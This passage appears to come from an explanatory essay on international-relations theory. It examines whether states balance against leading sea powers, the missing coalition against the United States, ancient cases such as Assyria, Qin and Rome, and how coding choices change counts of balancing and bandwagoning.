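The 2010 article applies the same question to the strongest state at sea. This was the Dutch Republic in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States more recently. If great powers balance against whoever is strongest, coalitions against these states should have become larger and more frequent as their lead grew.

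Levy and Thompson found the reverse. When power in the global maritime system was more concentrated, balancing coalitions were fewer and smaller. Alliances with the leading sea power were more frequent and larger than alliances against it. Their conclusion, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Thinking About a Day Without Sea Power*, applies the finding to both naval power and the economic strength that accompanies it.

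Great powers did sometimes form coalitions against the leading sea power. The table lists some well-known cases from general history as illustrations, not as a representative sample.

| Leading sea power | Main states against it | Main states on its side |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic, 1672–74 | France and England | Spain and the Austrian emperor, from 1673 |
| Britain, 1778–83 | France, Spain and the Dutch Republic | None |
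| Britain, 1914–18 | Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire | France, Russia, Italy, Japan and the United States |
| United States, 1950s | Soviet Union and China | Britain, France, West Germany and Japan |

The war of 1778–83 is the best example of balancing against a sea power. France joined the American colonists' revolt against Britain, Spain followed in 1779, and Britain went to war with the Dutch at the end of 1780. Britain had no great-power ally and lost thirteen colonies. No state was threatening to dominate Europe at the time, so France could spend heavily on its navy, and Britain could not find allies who feared the French army.

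In the two twentieth-century cases, the leading sea power had many allies because its opponents included a strong land power near those allies, so the alliances are hard to interpret as support for the sea power alone. France, for example, fought alongside Britain in 1914 because Germany had invaded it. A study of Europe would count this as balancing against the strongest land power, while a study of the maritime system would count it as allying with the leading sea power.

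Spain's alliance with France from 1796 to 1808 raises the same difficulty, because Spain was balancing against Britain, the strongest naval power in the world, while bandwagoning with the strongest army in Europe. Similarly, Whiteneck called the coalitions against Napoleon a long-term form of bandwagoning with Britain.

Thompson (2011), in *Dehio, Long Cycles, and the Geohistorical Context of Structural Transition*, had already argued for studying the land and sea systems together. Ludwig Dehio, a German historian, had described the rise and fall of would-be hegemons in continental Europe, while researchers in Thompson's own field studied the rise and fall of sea powers. In Dehio's account, continental bids for hegemony failed largely because states on Europe's edges brought in strength from outside the continent. Britain paid Austrian, Prussian and Russian armies in the wars with France,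 and the United States supplied money and troops in both world wars.

European balancing thus relied on a rich state that the continental hegemon could not easily invade. Levy and Thompson thought, based on such features, that distinctive arrangements had shaped the European and global systems and that the patterns probably did not generalise to other systems.

### Why armies might frighten great powers more than navies

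The blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) reproduces at length Levy and Thompson's explanation, which starts from the premise that governments most value keeping their territory and political system. A large army can cross a frontier, seize land, depose the rulers and impose a new social order. A dominant land power builds such an army to defend its borders and enlarge its empire, so its neighbours have good reason to arm and ally against it.

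A leading sea power usually has a smaller army than a leading land power, and it builds its navy mainly to protect and expand trade. It can profit from foreign markets without governing the other great powers that trade in them. Those powers may resent the terms of trade, but they have less to fear from them than from an invasion. In 1915 Norman Angell, a British writer whom Levy and Thompson quote, asked why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism".

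The explanation also predicts that a leading sea power will face more opposition from rival sea powers than from land powers, because navies threaten other navies and other trading states. England's decision to join Louis XIV's attack on the Dutch in 1672 fits this prediction, since the English and the Dutch were competing for trade and had already fought two naval wars.

A great power may join the leading sea power to get help against a neighbouring land power, which is balancing. It may also want access to the leader's markets, which is close to what small states seek from shelter, or a share of the spoils in a war it expects the leader to win, which is bandwagoning in Schweller's sense. The finding that great powers ally with sea powers therefore doesn't show how many of them were bandwagoning.

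In a 2011 exchange in the journal International Security, David Blagden questioned the division between sea powers and continental powers, and Levy and Thompson defended it. The division is less sharp than it sounds. Navies carry armies, as the British and American navies did in the Normandy landings of 1944. They can also threaten a country's survival without landing troops. The American oil embargo of 1941 put Japan's war effort at risk within months, and Japan went to war partly to escape it.

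Some of this is consistent with the theory. Under the theory, sea powers threaten other great powers less than land powers do, which leaves room for some threat, and Japan was a sea power of the kind that should fear the leader most. Landing on a coast defended by a great power is also very difficult, and the Normandy landings succeeded while most of the German army was fighting the Soviet Union. Embargoes and blockades are a more serious problem for the argument, because they let a sea power put great pressure on a land power without invading.

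This pressure has probably grown as countries have come to depend more on the sea. *By Land or by Sea (2025)* reports that ships deliver 90 per cent of traded goods by weight and undersea cables carry 99 per cent of international communications. It describes the resulting order as broadly beneficial, since a coalition of coastal states can keep the seas safe for everyone. The same dependence would make exclusion from that order more harmful, which gives governments a reason to stay on good terms with the strongest navy whether or not they trust it.

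### The missing coalition against the United States

After the Soviet Union collapsed, several realists expected other states to form a counterweight to the United States. Waltz and the American political scientist Christopher Layne predicted in the early 1990s that new great powers would emerge to do so. In 2006, Layne admitted that these predictions had been wrong, but he still thought the reasoning was correct and suggested that China's rise might gradually be fulfilling them.

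*Unrest Assured* reports that two decades after the Soviet collapse, the United States accounted for close to half of the world's military spending and had an ocean-going navy superior to all others combined. Its budget for military research and development alone equalled 80 per cent of China's total defence spending. Yet most of the richest and strongest states remained its allies.

Levy and Thompson argue that the lack of a coalition against the United States is unsurprising. They regard the United States as the latest in a series of leading sea powers, and great powers usually did not combine against the earlier ones either. In their view, scholars who expected a coalition had applied a rule about European land powers to a sea power.

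Other scholars stress distance. John Mearsheimer argues that water makes it very hard for any state to conquer great powers on another continent, so the United States could not have overrun Europe or north-east Asia. Frendem adds that continental powers rarely have the resources to threaten a state across the water, because they need their armies against one another. They would need a strong alliance to do so, and an offshore state can prevent one by promising support and threatening hostility, a strategy he calls "divide and deter". The American opening to China in 1972, when China feared the Soviet Union more than it feared the United States, looks like a successful use of this strategy.

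Distance is hard to separate from sea power because Britain and the United States, both leading sea powers, were also protected by water. The Dutch Republic is the exception because it shared a continent with its rivals. It had a small army and never threatened to conquer France, which supports Levy and Thompson's argument, but one case is not enough to settle the question.

A third group of scholars credits American restraint. They argue that the United States consulted its allies, accepted rules it had helped to write, and did not try to take other great powers' territory, so those powers had little reason to fear for their independence. Layne disputes this account. He argues that many states have tried to gain more freedom from American control, even when they did not expect an American attack. He calls this "leash-slipping" and gives the European Union's attempts to build its own military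 capacity as an example.

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 tested the restraint explanation, because the United States went to war over the objections of France, Germany and Russia. These governments denied it a United Nations resolution authorising the war, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from Turkish territory. Some scholars call such resistance soft balancing, the use of diplomacy and institutions to hinder a stronger state without confronting it militarily. Others consider it ordinary disagreement over policy. The resistance didn't stop the invasion, and none of the three European powers later formed a military alliance against the United States. France instead rejoined NATO's military command in 2009.

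William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the American lead was too large to challenge. In the coalition model described earlier, this means that success would require more states than could plausibly join. A state that tried to catch up alone would frighten its neighbours long before it matched the United States, and they could turn to Washington for help. If Wohlforth is right, weak opposition after 1991 is poor evidence of whether states liked or trusted the United States. His argument also implies that a potential hegemon may provoke coalitions while it is rising but face none once it is far enough ahead.

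### The position in 2025 and 2026

The explanations make different predictions about what should happen now that China has become much stronger and the United States has treated its allies more roughly.

If the American lead prevented balancing, opposition should grow as the lead shrinks. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the American share of world military spending had fallen to about 37 per cent by 2024, against about 12 per cent for China. According to an article from CIRSD, a policy institute in Belgrade, the two countries are the leading naval powers, but the United States has less industrial capacity than China to replace lost ships. The article compares this weakness, with reservations, to Japan's in 1942. Unlike Japan then, the United States has a worldwide network of allies with large shipyards.

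China's naval build-up is internal balancing by almost any definition. External balancing has been weaker. In February 2022 China and Russia announced a partnership without limits, and they hold joint military exercises, but as of 2025 no treaty obliged either to fight for the other. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, both condemned the attack but neither sent forces to defend Iran. Overall, this opposition is stronger than what the United States faced in the 1990s but much weaker than the coalitions against Louis XIV or Napoleon.

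If American restraint was the main reason for the lack of balancing, allies should have begun to turn away in 2025, when Donald Trump imposed tariffs on them and would not rule out taking Greenland by force. European governments began to spend much more on defence, and at a NATO summit that June, members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035. But Trump had demanded this target, and the new forces were meant mainly to counter Russia. The spending could also let Europe act without the United States, so it is about equally consistent with balancing against Russia, loyalty to Washington and Layne's leash-slipping. The reasons governments give, and what they do if the Russian threat recedes, would be better evidence of their motives than their budgets.

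European rearmament has also revived worry about land power. *Europes Next Hegemon* (2026) warns that Germany's military build-up could leave Europe more divided and mistrustful. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, tried to avoid this after the Second World War by placing German forces inside a European army or NATO. The warning is consistent with Levy and Thompson's mechanism, since a strong German army would be much closer to Poland and France than the American navy's home ports are. But it is a forecast, and Poland and France are still Germany's allies.

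### What great powers can and cannot tell us about weaker states

Levy and Thompson's samples include only great powers, so they do not measure how often weaker states balanced. This restriction excludes most states that have ever existed. Levy's widely used 1983 list of great powers since 1495 never includes more than eight at a time, and Bavaria, Romania, Belgium, Jordan, Finland and Iceland are not on it.

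The explanation for the maritime result also applies poorly to weak states. Great powers could be relaxed about British and American strength partly because they were strong themselves. Levy and Thompson stress that economic dominance does not require political control over other great powers, but sea powers have often taken control of weaker countries. Britain conquered most of India while its navy was protecting trade, and in 1842 its naval expedition forced China to give up Hong Kong and open five ports. A sea power can also threaten its land neighbours, as when the United States took about half of Mexico's territory in the 1840s.

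The states that clashed with the United States after 1991 were mostly weak and had little help. Iraq, Serbia, Afghanistan's Taliban government and Libya all fought American forces without a great power on their side in the fighting. North Korea armed itself and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Libya instead gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, American and European aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government.

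## State systems outside modern Europe

Levy and Thompson doubted that the patterns they found among European great powers would hold elsewhere. Waltz was more confident and wrote that hegemony has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested his claim on state systems that had not shaped balance-of-power theory. One state dominated these systems about as often as several powers held each other in balance.

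### What the project covers and how it counts

The book's eight case studies cover the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome (in two chapters), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The contributors also published a joint article, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues' *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007). Political scientists call the number of dominant powers in a system its polarity. For a broader comparison, the book's conclusion counts how many decades each system spent with one, two or more such powers.

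*What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) reports that the survey covers more than forty systems and 7,500 years, and that balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. Written records go back only a little over 5,000 years, so the 7,500 years are presumably a sum across systems, some of which existed at the same time in different parts of the world.

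Researchers must read the surviving histories and judge how many states counted as great powers to assign a polarity to a decade. David Wilkinson, whose earlier work the editors cite, describes in *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC* how he classified the Near East at ten-year intervals using the seven categories below. The last column applies Kaufman and colleagues' distinction between balanced and dominated systems.

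| Category | Situation | Balanced or dominated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpolar | Many small states and no great power | Neither |
| Multipolar | More than three great powers | Balanced |
| Tripolar | Three great powers | Balanced |
| Bipolar | Two great powers | Balanced |
| Unipolar | One superpower that most other states do not follow | Dominated |
| Hegemonic | One superpower with self-governing subject allies | Dominated |
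| Empire | One centralised state rules most of the land and people | Dominated |

Wilkinson called a system hegemonic only if other states behaved like subordinates, for example by paying tribute, and not merely because a king claimed supremacy. But much of his evidence comes from the inscriptions of boastful conquerors, and the records have gaps. He usually took a short gap to mean that a state had turned inward, and a long one to mean that it had collapsed. His codings for every tenth year therefore look more precise than the evidence allows.

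Counting decades also gives great weight to long-lasting outcomes. Suppose seven states compete for 200 years until one conquers the rest and rules for another 200. The count would be 20 balanced decades and 20 dominated ones, although balancing failed only once. The 20 decades of empire are also not evidence that states chose not to resist, because few independent states remained by then to make that choice.

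The even split is good evidence against Waltz's view that a balance is the normal condition of state systems, but it doesn't measure how often weaker states tried to create one. According to Oxford University Press, most systems moved towards dominance by a single power over time, and Europe was exceptional in avoiding it. Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025), in *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, likewise find that in all complex, hierarchical systems a single power at times rose above the others.

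The case studies give more evidence of what states tried to do. Kaufman and colleagues count an action as balancing only if it aims to check a state that could dominate the whole system. They count allying with such a state against a nearby enemy as bandwagoning, even if the enemy is the more urgent danger. Walt would call that alliance balancing, so they should find less balancing than he would in the same events.

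Most Greek city-states did not resist Persia's invasion in 480 BC, but the coalition that fought back won. A bronze column at Delphi lists 31 cities that fought the Persians. Greece had several hundred city-states, though many were small or far from the fighting. Argos stayed neutral, and Thebes fought on the Persian side. Counting only outcomes would record a success for balancing and miss that most Greek states hid or bandwagoned.

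### Assyria

Assyria, in what is now northern Iraq, met strong resistance from the beginning. In 853 BC its king, Shalmaneser III, fought a coalition of Damascus, Hamath, Israel and several smaller states at Qarqar in Syria. He claimed a great victory in an inscription, but he went home without taking Damascus and fought the coalition three more times in the next eight years. The coalition broke up after a usurper, Hazael, took the throne in Damascus. When Shalmaneser returned in 841 BC, Damascus fought alone and Israel paid him tribute.

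A revolt inside Assyria then gave the small states a respite. From 745 BC Tiglath-Pileser III resumed the conquests. Earlier kings had often settled for tribute, but he turned many defeated kingdoms into provinces under Assyrian governors and deported much of their population, which made rebellion harder.

Opposition to Assyria continued, but its neighbours also fought one another. Around 734 BC Damascus and Israel attacked Judah, probably to force it into an alliance against Assyria. According to the Bible, King Ahaz of Judah asked the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser for help and sent him silver and gold. Assyria captured Damascus in 732 BC and Israel's capital about ten years later. Ahaz had good reason to fear the armies outside Jerusalem more than a distant empire, but his appeal helped Assyria destroy two of the states between it and Judah.

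Babylonia and its neighbour Elam fought Assyria repeatedly over the following decades, and lost. Assyria sacked Babylon in 689 BC, invaded Egypt in 671 and sacked the Elamite city of Susa in the 640s. A coalition of Babylonians and Medes, a people from Iran, eventually brought Assyria down, destroying its capital, Nineveh, in 612 BC. By then disputes over the throne had weakened Assyria. Egypt, which Assyria had once occupied, was sending troops to help it against Babylon. The states around Assyria tried to balance against it many times in two and a half centuries, but they rarely all did so at the same time.

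### Qin's conquest of China

By the fourth century BC, seven large states were competing for power in China: Qin, Chu, Qi, Yan, Zhao, Wei and Han. They sometimes balanced against a threatening rival. When Wei besieged Zhao's capital in 354 BC, Qi attacked Wei and defeated it, and Qi did the same to help Han about twelve years later. In 284 BC, several states joined forces against Qi after it annexed the smaller state of Song. Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* examines why balancing succeeded against Wei and Qi but failed against Qin, which conquered all six of its rivals by 221 BC.

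Part of the answer is that the earlier successes helped Qin. It had joined the coalition of 284 BC, which overran most of Qi's territory. Qi regained its independence five years later but never recovered its former strength, and Qin no longer had an equal in the east.

Qin's rivals formed coalitions against it. Five states attacked it in 318 BC and failed. Qi, Han and Wei did better between 298 and 296 BC, when they broke through the pass that protected Qin's heartland and recovered some land. Another coalition defeated a Qin army in 247 BC, and a last one failed in 241 BC. No coalition stayed together long enough to reduce Qin's power permanently.

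Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, compares ancient China with Europe between 1495 and 1815. She argues that theories of balancing give too little weight to what a would-be conqueror can do to prevent balancing. Such a state can, as Qin did, divide, deceive and terrorise its opponents, and reform its own government to get more out of its people and its conquests.

In 313 BC Qin persuaded Chu to abandon an alliance with Qi. According to the traditional histories, Qin's envoy promised Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* was roughly 400 metres) and, once Chu had broken with Qi, offered only six. Chu attacked in anger and lost territory. The story may be embellished, but Qin certainly made a policy of courting distant states while it attacked its neighbours. In 260 BC it destroyed Zhao's main army at Changping, after Qi had refused to send Zhao grain. Between 230 and 221 BC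 it conquered Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and finally Qi, whose chief minister had reportedly taken Qin's bribes and advised his king not to help the others.

Qin's reforms had begun in the 350s BC under the minister Shang Yang. The state registered households, taxed farmers directly and promoted soldiers for killing enemies. Hui argues that such reforms make distant campaigns easier to supply and conquered land easier to exploit, so each conquest helps provide resources for the next. European rulers more often relied on mercenaries, borrowed money and officials who had bought their posts.

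Hui thinks that competition between states may or may not end in domination, and that much depends on the strategies both sides choose. With only two systems to compare, it is hard to say how much Qin's reforms mattered relative to its enemies' mistakes. But Qi's inaction would have done much less harm if Qin had been unable to use what it conquered.

### Rome and the Greek states

In one of the book's two chapters on Rome, the historian Arthur Eckstein examines a crisis in the eastern Mediterranean around 200 BC. Macedon, Ptolemaic Egypt and the Seleucid kingdom, based in Syria, had dominated the region. Egypt weakened after a child inherited its throne in 204 BC. Philip V of Macedon and the Seleucid king, Antiochus III, reportedly agreed to divide Egypt's possessions between them.

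Two smaller states, Rhodes and the kingdom of Pergamum in western Asia Minor, fought Philip V of Macedon and asked Rome to help. Rome had just defeated Carthage and was already the strongest state in the western Mediterranean. It declared war on Philip in 200 BC and defeated him in 197.

The kings never combined against Rome. Antiochus seized Egyptian territory while Philip was fighting the Romans. When Antiochus himself went to war with Rome in 192 BC, Philip helped the Roman army on its way to Asia, and in return Rome released his hostage son and cancelled the rest of his war payments. Rome defeated Antiochus within three years. Philip's successor, Perseus, then fought Rome with little outside help and lost his kingdom in 168 BC. Eckstein argued in a 2006 book that Rome had become the only great power in the Mediterranean by the 160s BC at the latest, according to a summary by the blogger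 ahorbinski.

Rhodes and Pergamum were balancing against the states that threatened them, as Walt would expect, and at first it worked. Philip was close and aggressive, while Rome was across the sea and withdrew its army from Greece in 194 BC. But by Kaufman and colleagues' definition, the two states were helping the eventual hegemon. After Rhodes offered to mediate between Rome and Perseus in 168 BC, Rome punished it by taking away territory and making Delos a duty-free port, which drew trade away from Rhodes.

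Eckstein attributes Rome's success more to its skill in managing allies and absorbing outsiders than to its aggression, since its rivals were just as aggressive. Rome granted citizenship to many of the communities it defeated in Italy and required others to supply soldiers. It could therefore lose perhaps 50,000 men to Hannibal at Cannae in 216 BC and still win the war.

### Why opposition failed

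Kaufman and colleagues draw on several theories to explain such failures, starting with the collective-action problem. Qi could hope that Zhao would stop Qin, and Antiochus could hope that Rome and Philip would exhaust each other, but both later had to fight the winner.

Uncertainty about which state was the main threat also mattered. Where several states are expanding, opposing one may help another, as happened when a coalition ruined Qi and when Greek states appealed to Rome. A government in Rhodes in 201 BC did not know which state would become the hegemon, and had no obvious reason to fear Rome more than Macedon.

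The third cause is the conqueror's capacity to absorb what it takes. Suppose a conqueror with a strength of 4 faces three rivals with a strength of 3 each, who together far outmatch it. If it conquers one of them and can use all of that rival's resources, its strength rises to 7, and the other two, with a combined strength of 6, can no longer match it. If it can use only a third of those resources, its strength rises to 5, and the two survivors can still stop it. A late coalition may therefore be enough to stop a conqueror that administers its gains badly, but not one like Qin.

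Rivals could in principle balance internally by copying the conqueror's reforms, but Kaufman and colleagues point out that such reforms hurt powerful people inside the state. In Chu, for example, the minister Wu Qi tried to curb the nobility, and nobles killed him in 381 BC, as soon as the king who protected him died. Qin's nobles killed Shang Yang too, but Qin kept his reforms.

New powers that enter a system can preserve its balance, as Russia and the United States did in Europe. Qin's rivals had no comparable outsider to call on. But an outsider may also end up in control, as Rome did in Greece. Rome entered Greek politics as one of several distant powers, and the Greeks who invited it expected to use its strength.

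At least some people in the ancient world understood the balance of power. The British scholars Herbert Butterfield and Martin Wight therefore went too far with another explanation, that the ancient world had no balance-of-power system because it lacked the concept. The Greek historian Polybius praised Hiero of Syracuse, an ally of Rome, for helping Carthage around 240 BC, because Hiero saw that no state should become so strong that others could not defend their rights against it. Understanding the principle did not save Syracuse, which Rome captured in 212 BC.

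### East Asia from 1300 to 1900

Weaker states resisted and lost in the cases so far, but the political scientist David Kang describes a system in which they seldom resisted. China was far stronger than Korea, Vietnam or Japan for most of the period from 1300 to 1900, yet they did not ally against it. Korea and Vietnam sent tribute and acknowledged the Chinese emperor as their superior. China gave gifts in return and mostly left them to govern themselves. Kang explains the system's stability by China's strength, by trade and by a shared understanding that China ranked highest.

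In later work he counted only two wars among these four states between 1368 and 1841. China occupied Vietnam from 1407 until a rebellion drove it out in the 1420s, after which Vietnam resumed sending tribute. Japan invaded Korea in 1592, and China sent an army to defend it. Korea therefore received protection in return for its deference, much as small states do under shelter.

Yuan-kang Wang, a critic of such cultural explanations, argues in *Harmony and War* (2011) that Chinese rulers expanded when they were strong and turned to defence when weak. The Yongle emperor occupied Vietnam and led five campaigns into Mongolia. China became much more cautious after the Mongols captured one of his successors in 1449. Wang attributes the long peace with Korea and Japan less to shared values than to China's strength and the difficulty of conquering either country.

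Wang is right that China was not generally peaceful, and Kang's count of two wars looks like weaker evidence of peace once we include the steppe. But Korea's conduct is hard to explain by strength alone, and China's legitimacy seems to have mattered as well as its power. In 1636 Korea stayed loyal to the declining Ming dynasty and refused to recognise the Manchu ruler as emperor, although the Manchus were a rising power on its border. The Manchus invaded that winter and forced the king to submit.

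Under either account, the lack of a coalition does not show that Korea, Vietnam and Japan bandwagoned in the same way. Korea accepted a protector, while Japan paid no tribute after the mid-sixteenth century and largely kept its distance, which is closer to hiding. The three were also far apart, so it is hard to see how Vietnam could have helped Korea in a war.

### What the project refutes

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni disputed the project's conclusions in *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (2009), and *The Comedy of Errors?* defended them in reply. The cases of Assyria, Qin and Rome contradict balance-of-power theory as a claim about outcomes but give it some support as a claim about behaviour, because all three conquerors faced armed coalitions or a succession of opponents. Kaufman and colleagues accept that the theory could be wrong about the outcome and still right about how states respond.

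We can't tell from the case studies how common those responses were. The editors chose them because testing a claim about all state systems requires evidence from outside modern Europe, and case after case ended in hegemony. Systems that ended in conquest can help explain why opposition fails, but they are a poor sample for estimating how often states attempt it.

The results also depend on where a researcher draws a system's boundary. Rome never conquered the Parthian empire to its east, so a historian who treats the two as parts of one system might see a rivalry between great powers. Kaufman and colleagues class a system as dominated if one state controls most of it. This rule is sensible because almost every empire has had independent neighbours, but researchers can still disagree about what "most" includes.

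Nexon reviewed the book with three others on the balance of power, and found strong evidence in them that international politics does not naturally tend towards a balance. In a post about the review on the blog Duck of Minerva, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), he wrote that this evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, and that a weaker version is consistent with it only if the pressures Waltz described are separated from his prediction about their result. Nexon doubts that defending the theory this way achieves much, because rival theories, including Gilpin's theory of hegemony, also accept that anarchy and relative power shape what states do. He recommends studying balancing as a subject in its own right, whatever happens to realism.

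## Why the counts disagree

Nexon recommends studying balancing as a subject in its own right, which requires deciding what to count. He notes that even realists increasingly disagree about how to define and measure it. Walt found balancing far more common than bandwagoning in the Middle East. Schroeder judged that most European states avoided balancing, and Savic and Shirkey found bandwagoning somewhat ahead in wars since 1816. These scholars studied different places and periods, so some of the difference may be real. But researchers can also get very different figures from the same events, depending on how they count them.

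### One crisis, counted in different ways

Suppose ten states face a rising power in a five-year war. Two of the three great powers among them fight the rising power throughout, and the third joins it. Of the seven small states, two join the rising power, four stay neutral, and one joins the opposing side in the last month, when the result is no longer in doubt. The table shows how much balancing a researcher would find in this case.

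| What the researcher counts | Balancing |
|---|---|
| All states | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| States that took a side | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Great powers | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Small states | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| All states, with the late joiner as a bandwagoner | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| States that took a side, with the late joiner as a bandwagoner | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| All states, if a great power counts ten times as much as a small one | 21 of 37 (57%) |
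| Months that each state spent fighting the rising power | 121 of 600 (20%) |
| Crises in which a balancing coalition formed | 1 of 1 (100%) |

All of these figures are correct, but they are useful for different questions. The figure for great powers or the weighted figure is the better guide to whether the rising power will meet serious resistance, because two great powers may be enough to stop it. The 14 per cent is more useful for predicting what a small state is likely to do.

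Four of the ten states in this crisis stayed neutral, making neutrality the most common response. If a researcher drops the neutral states, balancing and bandwagoning each rise from 30 to 50 per cent. Walt's list of alliances and Savic and Shirkey's list of states that entered wars both leave out states that neither balanced nor bandwagoned. This omission matters a great deal for small states, most of which tried to stay out of both world wars.

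States that join a war late are hard to classify because they oppose the rising power but also join the winning side. Bavaria did this in October 1813 and Turkey in February 1945. Researchers who classify states by whom they fought would count both as balancers, while those who classify them by which side was winning would count both as bandwagoners. The date on which a researcher records a state's position can matter just as much. Yugoslavia was Germany's ally on 26 March 1941 and was fighting a German invasion less than two weeks later.

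Researchers also have to decide which governments count as states. Sixteen German states bandwagoned with France in July 1806 by founding the Confederation of the Rhine. If each counts as much as Austria, their decisions outnumber all the occasions before 1815 on which Spain and the four great powers opposed to France went to war with it. Many statistical studies use the Correlates of War project's list of states, which before 1920 leaves out those with fewer than 500,000 people, including most members of the later German Confederation. Either choice is defensible, but counting every small state equally makes bandwagoning look much more common.

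### The same choices in a real dataset

Savic and Shirkey classified 87 voluntary entries into wars, of which 41 per cent were balancing. The table shows how changing these decisions one at a time affects that share.

| Change | Balancing | Bandwagoning | Share balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 51 | 41% |
| Count the 15 states that entered because someone attacked them as balancers | 51 | 51 | 50% |
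| Count nine members of the 1990–91 coalition against Iraq as bandwagoners, as Schweller's view of that coalition implies | 27 | 60 | 31% |
| Leave out 23 bandwagoners that joined American-led coalitions for reasons other than territory | 36 | 28 | 56% |

Each change has some merit. The last is the most useful for estimating how weak states respond to a conqueror, since many of the states it removes were in no direct danger. It also reverses the result, so Savic and Shirkey's total is poor evidence that threatened states usually bandwagon. The reversed result isn't good evidence that they usually balance either, because the count still omits states that stayed out.

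How researchers classify states under attack changes the count even more for the small neutrals of the Second World War. None of the twenty that were outside the war when it began chose to fight Germany before Germany attacked it, so by that standard none balanced. But the governments of Belgium, Greece, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Yugoslavia resisted or went into exile after Germany invaded, and all six signed the Allies' joint declaration of January 1942. Counting them as balancers raises the share from zero to 30 per cent.

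Schroeder would leave invaded states out. He wrote of Napoleon's opponents that "they resisted because France kept on attacking them" (quoted in Vasquez's study of realism, *The Power of Power Politics*). Excluding them makes sense if the question is whether states oppose a threat before it reaches them, but it should not imply that an invaded state has no choice. Denmark's government stayed in Copenhagen in April 1940 and cooperated with the German occupiers, while Norway's fought for two months and then continued the war from London. It is probably best to report invaded states separately, so that readers can see how much they affect the total.

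### When joining the stronger side counts as balancing

Schroeder objected that if researchers define balancing by threat, as Walt does, they can call almost any alignment balancing. Suppose the two small states in the invented crisis joined the rising power because they feared a neighbouring great power on the other side more. Under Walt's definition, they would be balancing against that neighbour, and the share of balancers would rise from 30 to 50 per cent of all states, and from 50 to 83 per cent of those that took a side. If the third great power also joined because it feared a rival more, every state that took a side would be balancing, although half of them fought for the rising power.

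Walt's definition of balancing does exclude some alignments, since he counted Jordan's alignment with Egypt in 1955–56 as bandwagoning. But most states have more than one neighbour to fear, and a historian who knows which side a state took can usually find a reason it might have feared the other. Schroeder's objection is therefore strongest where there is little evidence of what a government feared.

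The Elmans suggested widening the definition of threat to include domestic rivals, as David's theory of omnibalancing does (Elman et al.). This may well describe how some rulers think, but it would also reclassify evidence against Waltz's theory as evidence for it, without any new information about what states did.

Other scholars have widened the kinds of action that count. According to a review of T. V. Paul's *Restraining Great Powers* (2018), Paul set fairly restrictive conditions for soft balancing but still found that states, especially great powers, had regularly used sanctions, institutional obstruction and attacks on a rival's legitimacy since the Napoleonic Wars. Nexon thinks many objections to such a broad concept are weaker once scholars separate theories of balancing from balance-of-power theory. He has a point, because a historian can study sanctions without claiming that they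 keep power evenly distributed. But condemning a strong state is much less dangerous than fighting it. If two of the four neutrals in the invented crisis voted to condemn the rising power, a researcher who counted votes would report 50 per cent balancing instead of 30, even though the votes might have little effect on the rising power.

### Wars and concessions missing from the record

Levy's point about deterrence is a different kind of problem, because it concerns wars that never happened.

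Suppose strong states consider attacking a neighbour on twenty occasions. On twelve, their leaders correctly expect a coalition to form, so they do not attack. They attack on the other eight, and a coalition forms in two. A historian of these wars would find balancing in 2 of 8 cases, or 25 per cent, although states would have balanced on 14 of the 20 occasions, or 70 per cent. The wars are a biased sample because leaders chose to attack where they expected little resistance.

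A similar bias works in the opposite direction, because a threat can also succeed without a war. In March 1939 Germany demanded the Memel district from Lithuania, which gave it up within days. A list of wars or alliances would omit this concession. Nobody knows how many attacks potential coalitions prevented or how many concessions historians have overlooked, so we can't simply raise the estimate of balancing to allow for deterrence.

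Hindsight also distorts the counts. Vasquez warns that historians who know a great war is coming may read it back into earlier decisions. A government that was trying to avoid war altogether in 1938 can look like a buck-passer, leaving the fighting to others, to someone who knows what happened in 1940. Vasquez thinks appeasement better describes British and French policy in those years.

A better sample would start with threats, identified from what governments knew at the time, and record what every state within reach did, including those that did nothing. Reiter's study of small powers comes fairly close, because it includes states that failed to find an ally. But he distinguished only between alliance and neutrality, so his results don't show how many of the alliances were balancing.

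### Vasquez's charge against realism

The dispute about coding became a dispute about realism itself in 1997, when the *American Political Science Review* published John Vasquez's *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs* with replies from Waltz, Walt and several other realists. Vasquez accused realists of repeatedly revising the balancing claim to explain away its failures. He complained that they would not say which version was the true theory, so nobody could tell what evidence would refute it.

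Vasquez took his standard from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science. Lakatos observed that scientists seldom abandon a theory when they first find a contrary fact. They usually add or change a secondary assumption instead, which he thought was often reasonable. He called such a change progressive if it predicted something new that later evidence confirmed, and a series of changes degenerating if it did little more than accommodate the contrary facts.

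Vasquez traces the problem to Walt's finding that states balance against threats. Waltz had predicted that they would balance against power, so Vasquez considered the finding a refutation of Waltz, but Walt called his own theory a refinement of Waltz's. Schweller then argued that bandwagoning was more common than Walt had thought, and presented this as a return to an older realism that assumed states wanted power. Vasquez objected that balancing against power, balancing against threats and bandwagoning could now all count as evidence for realism. In the invented crisis, at least one of these realists could explain what each of the ten states did.

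He accepted theories that apply only under certain conditions, but he wanted the conditions to be more than labels. If half of all states balanced and half did not, a scholar could call the first group prudent and the second impaired, then announce that prudent states balance. This would explain nothing unless the scholar could tell which states were prudent before seeing what they did.

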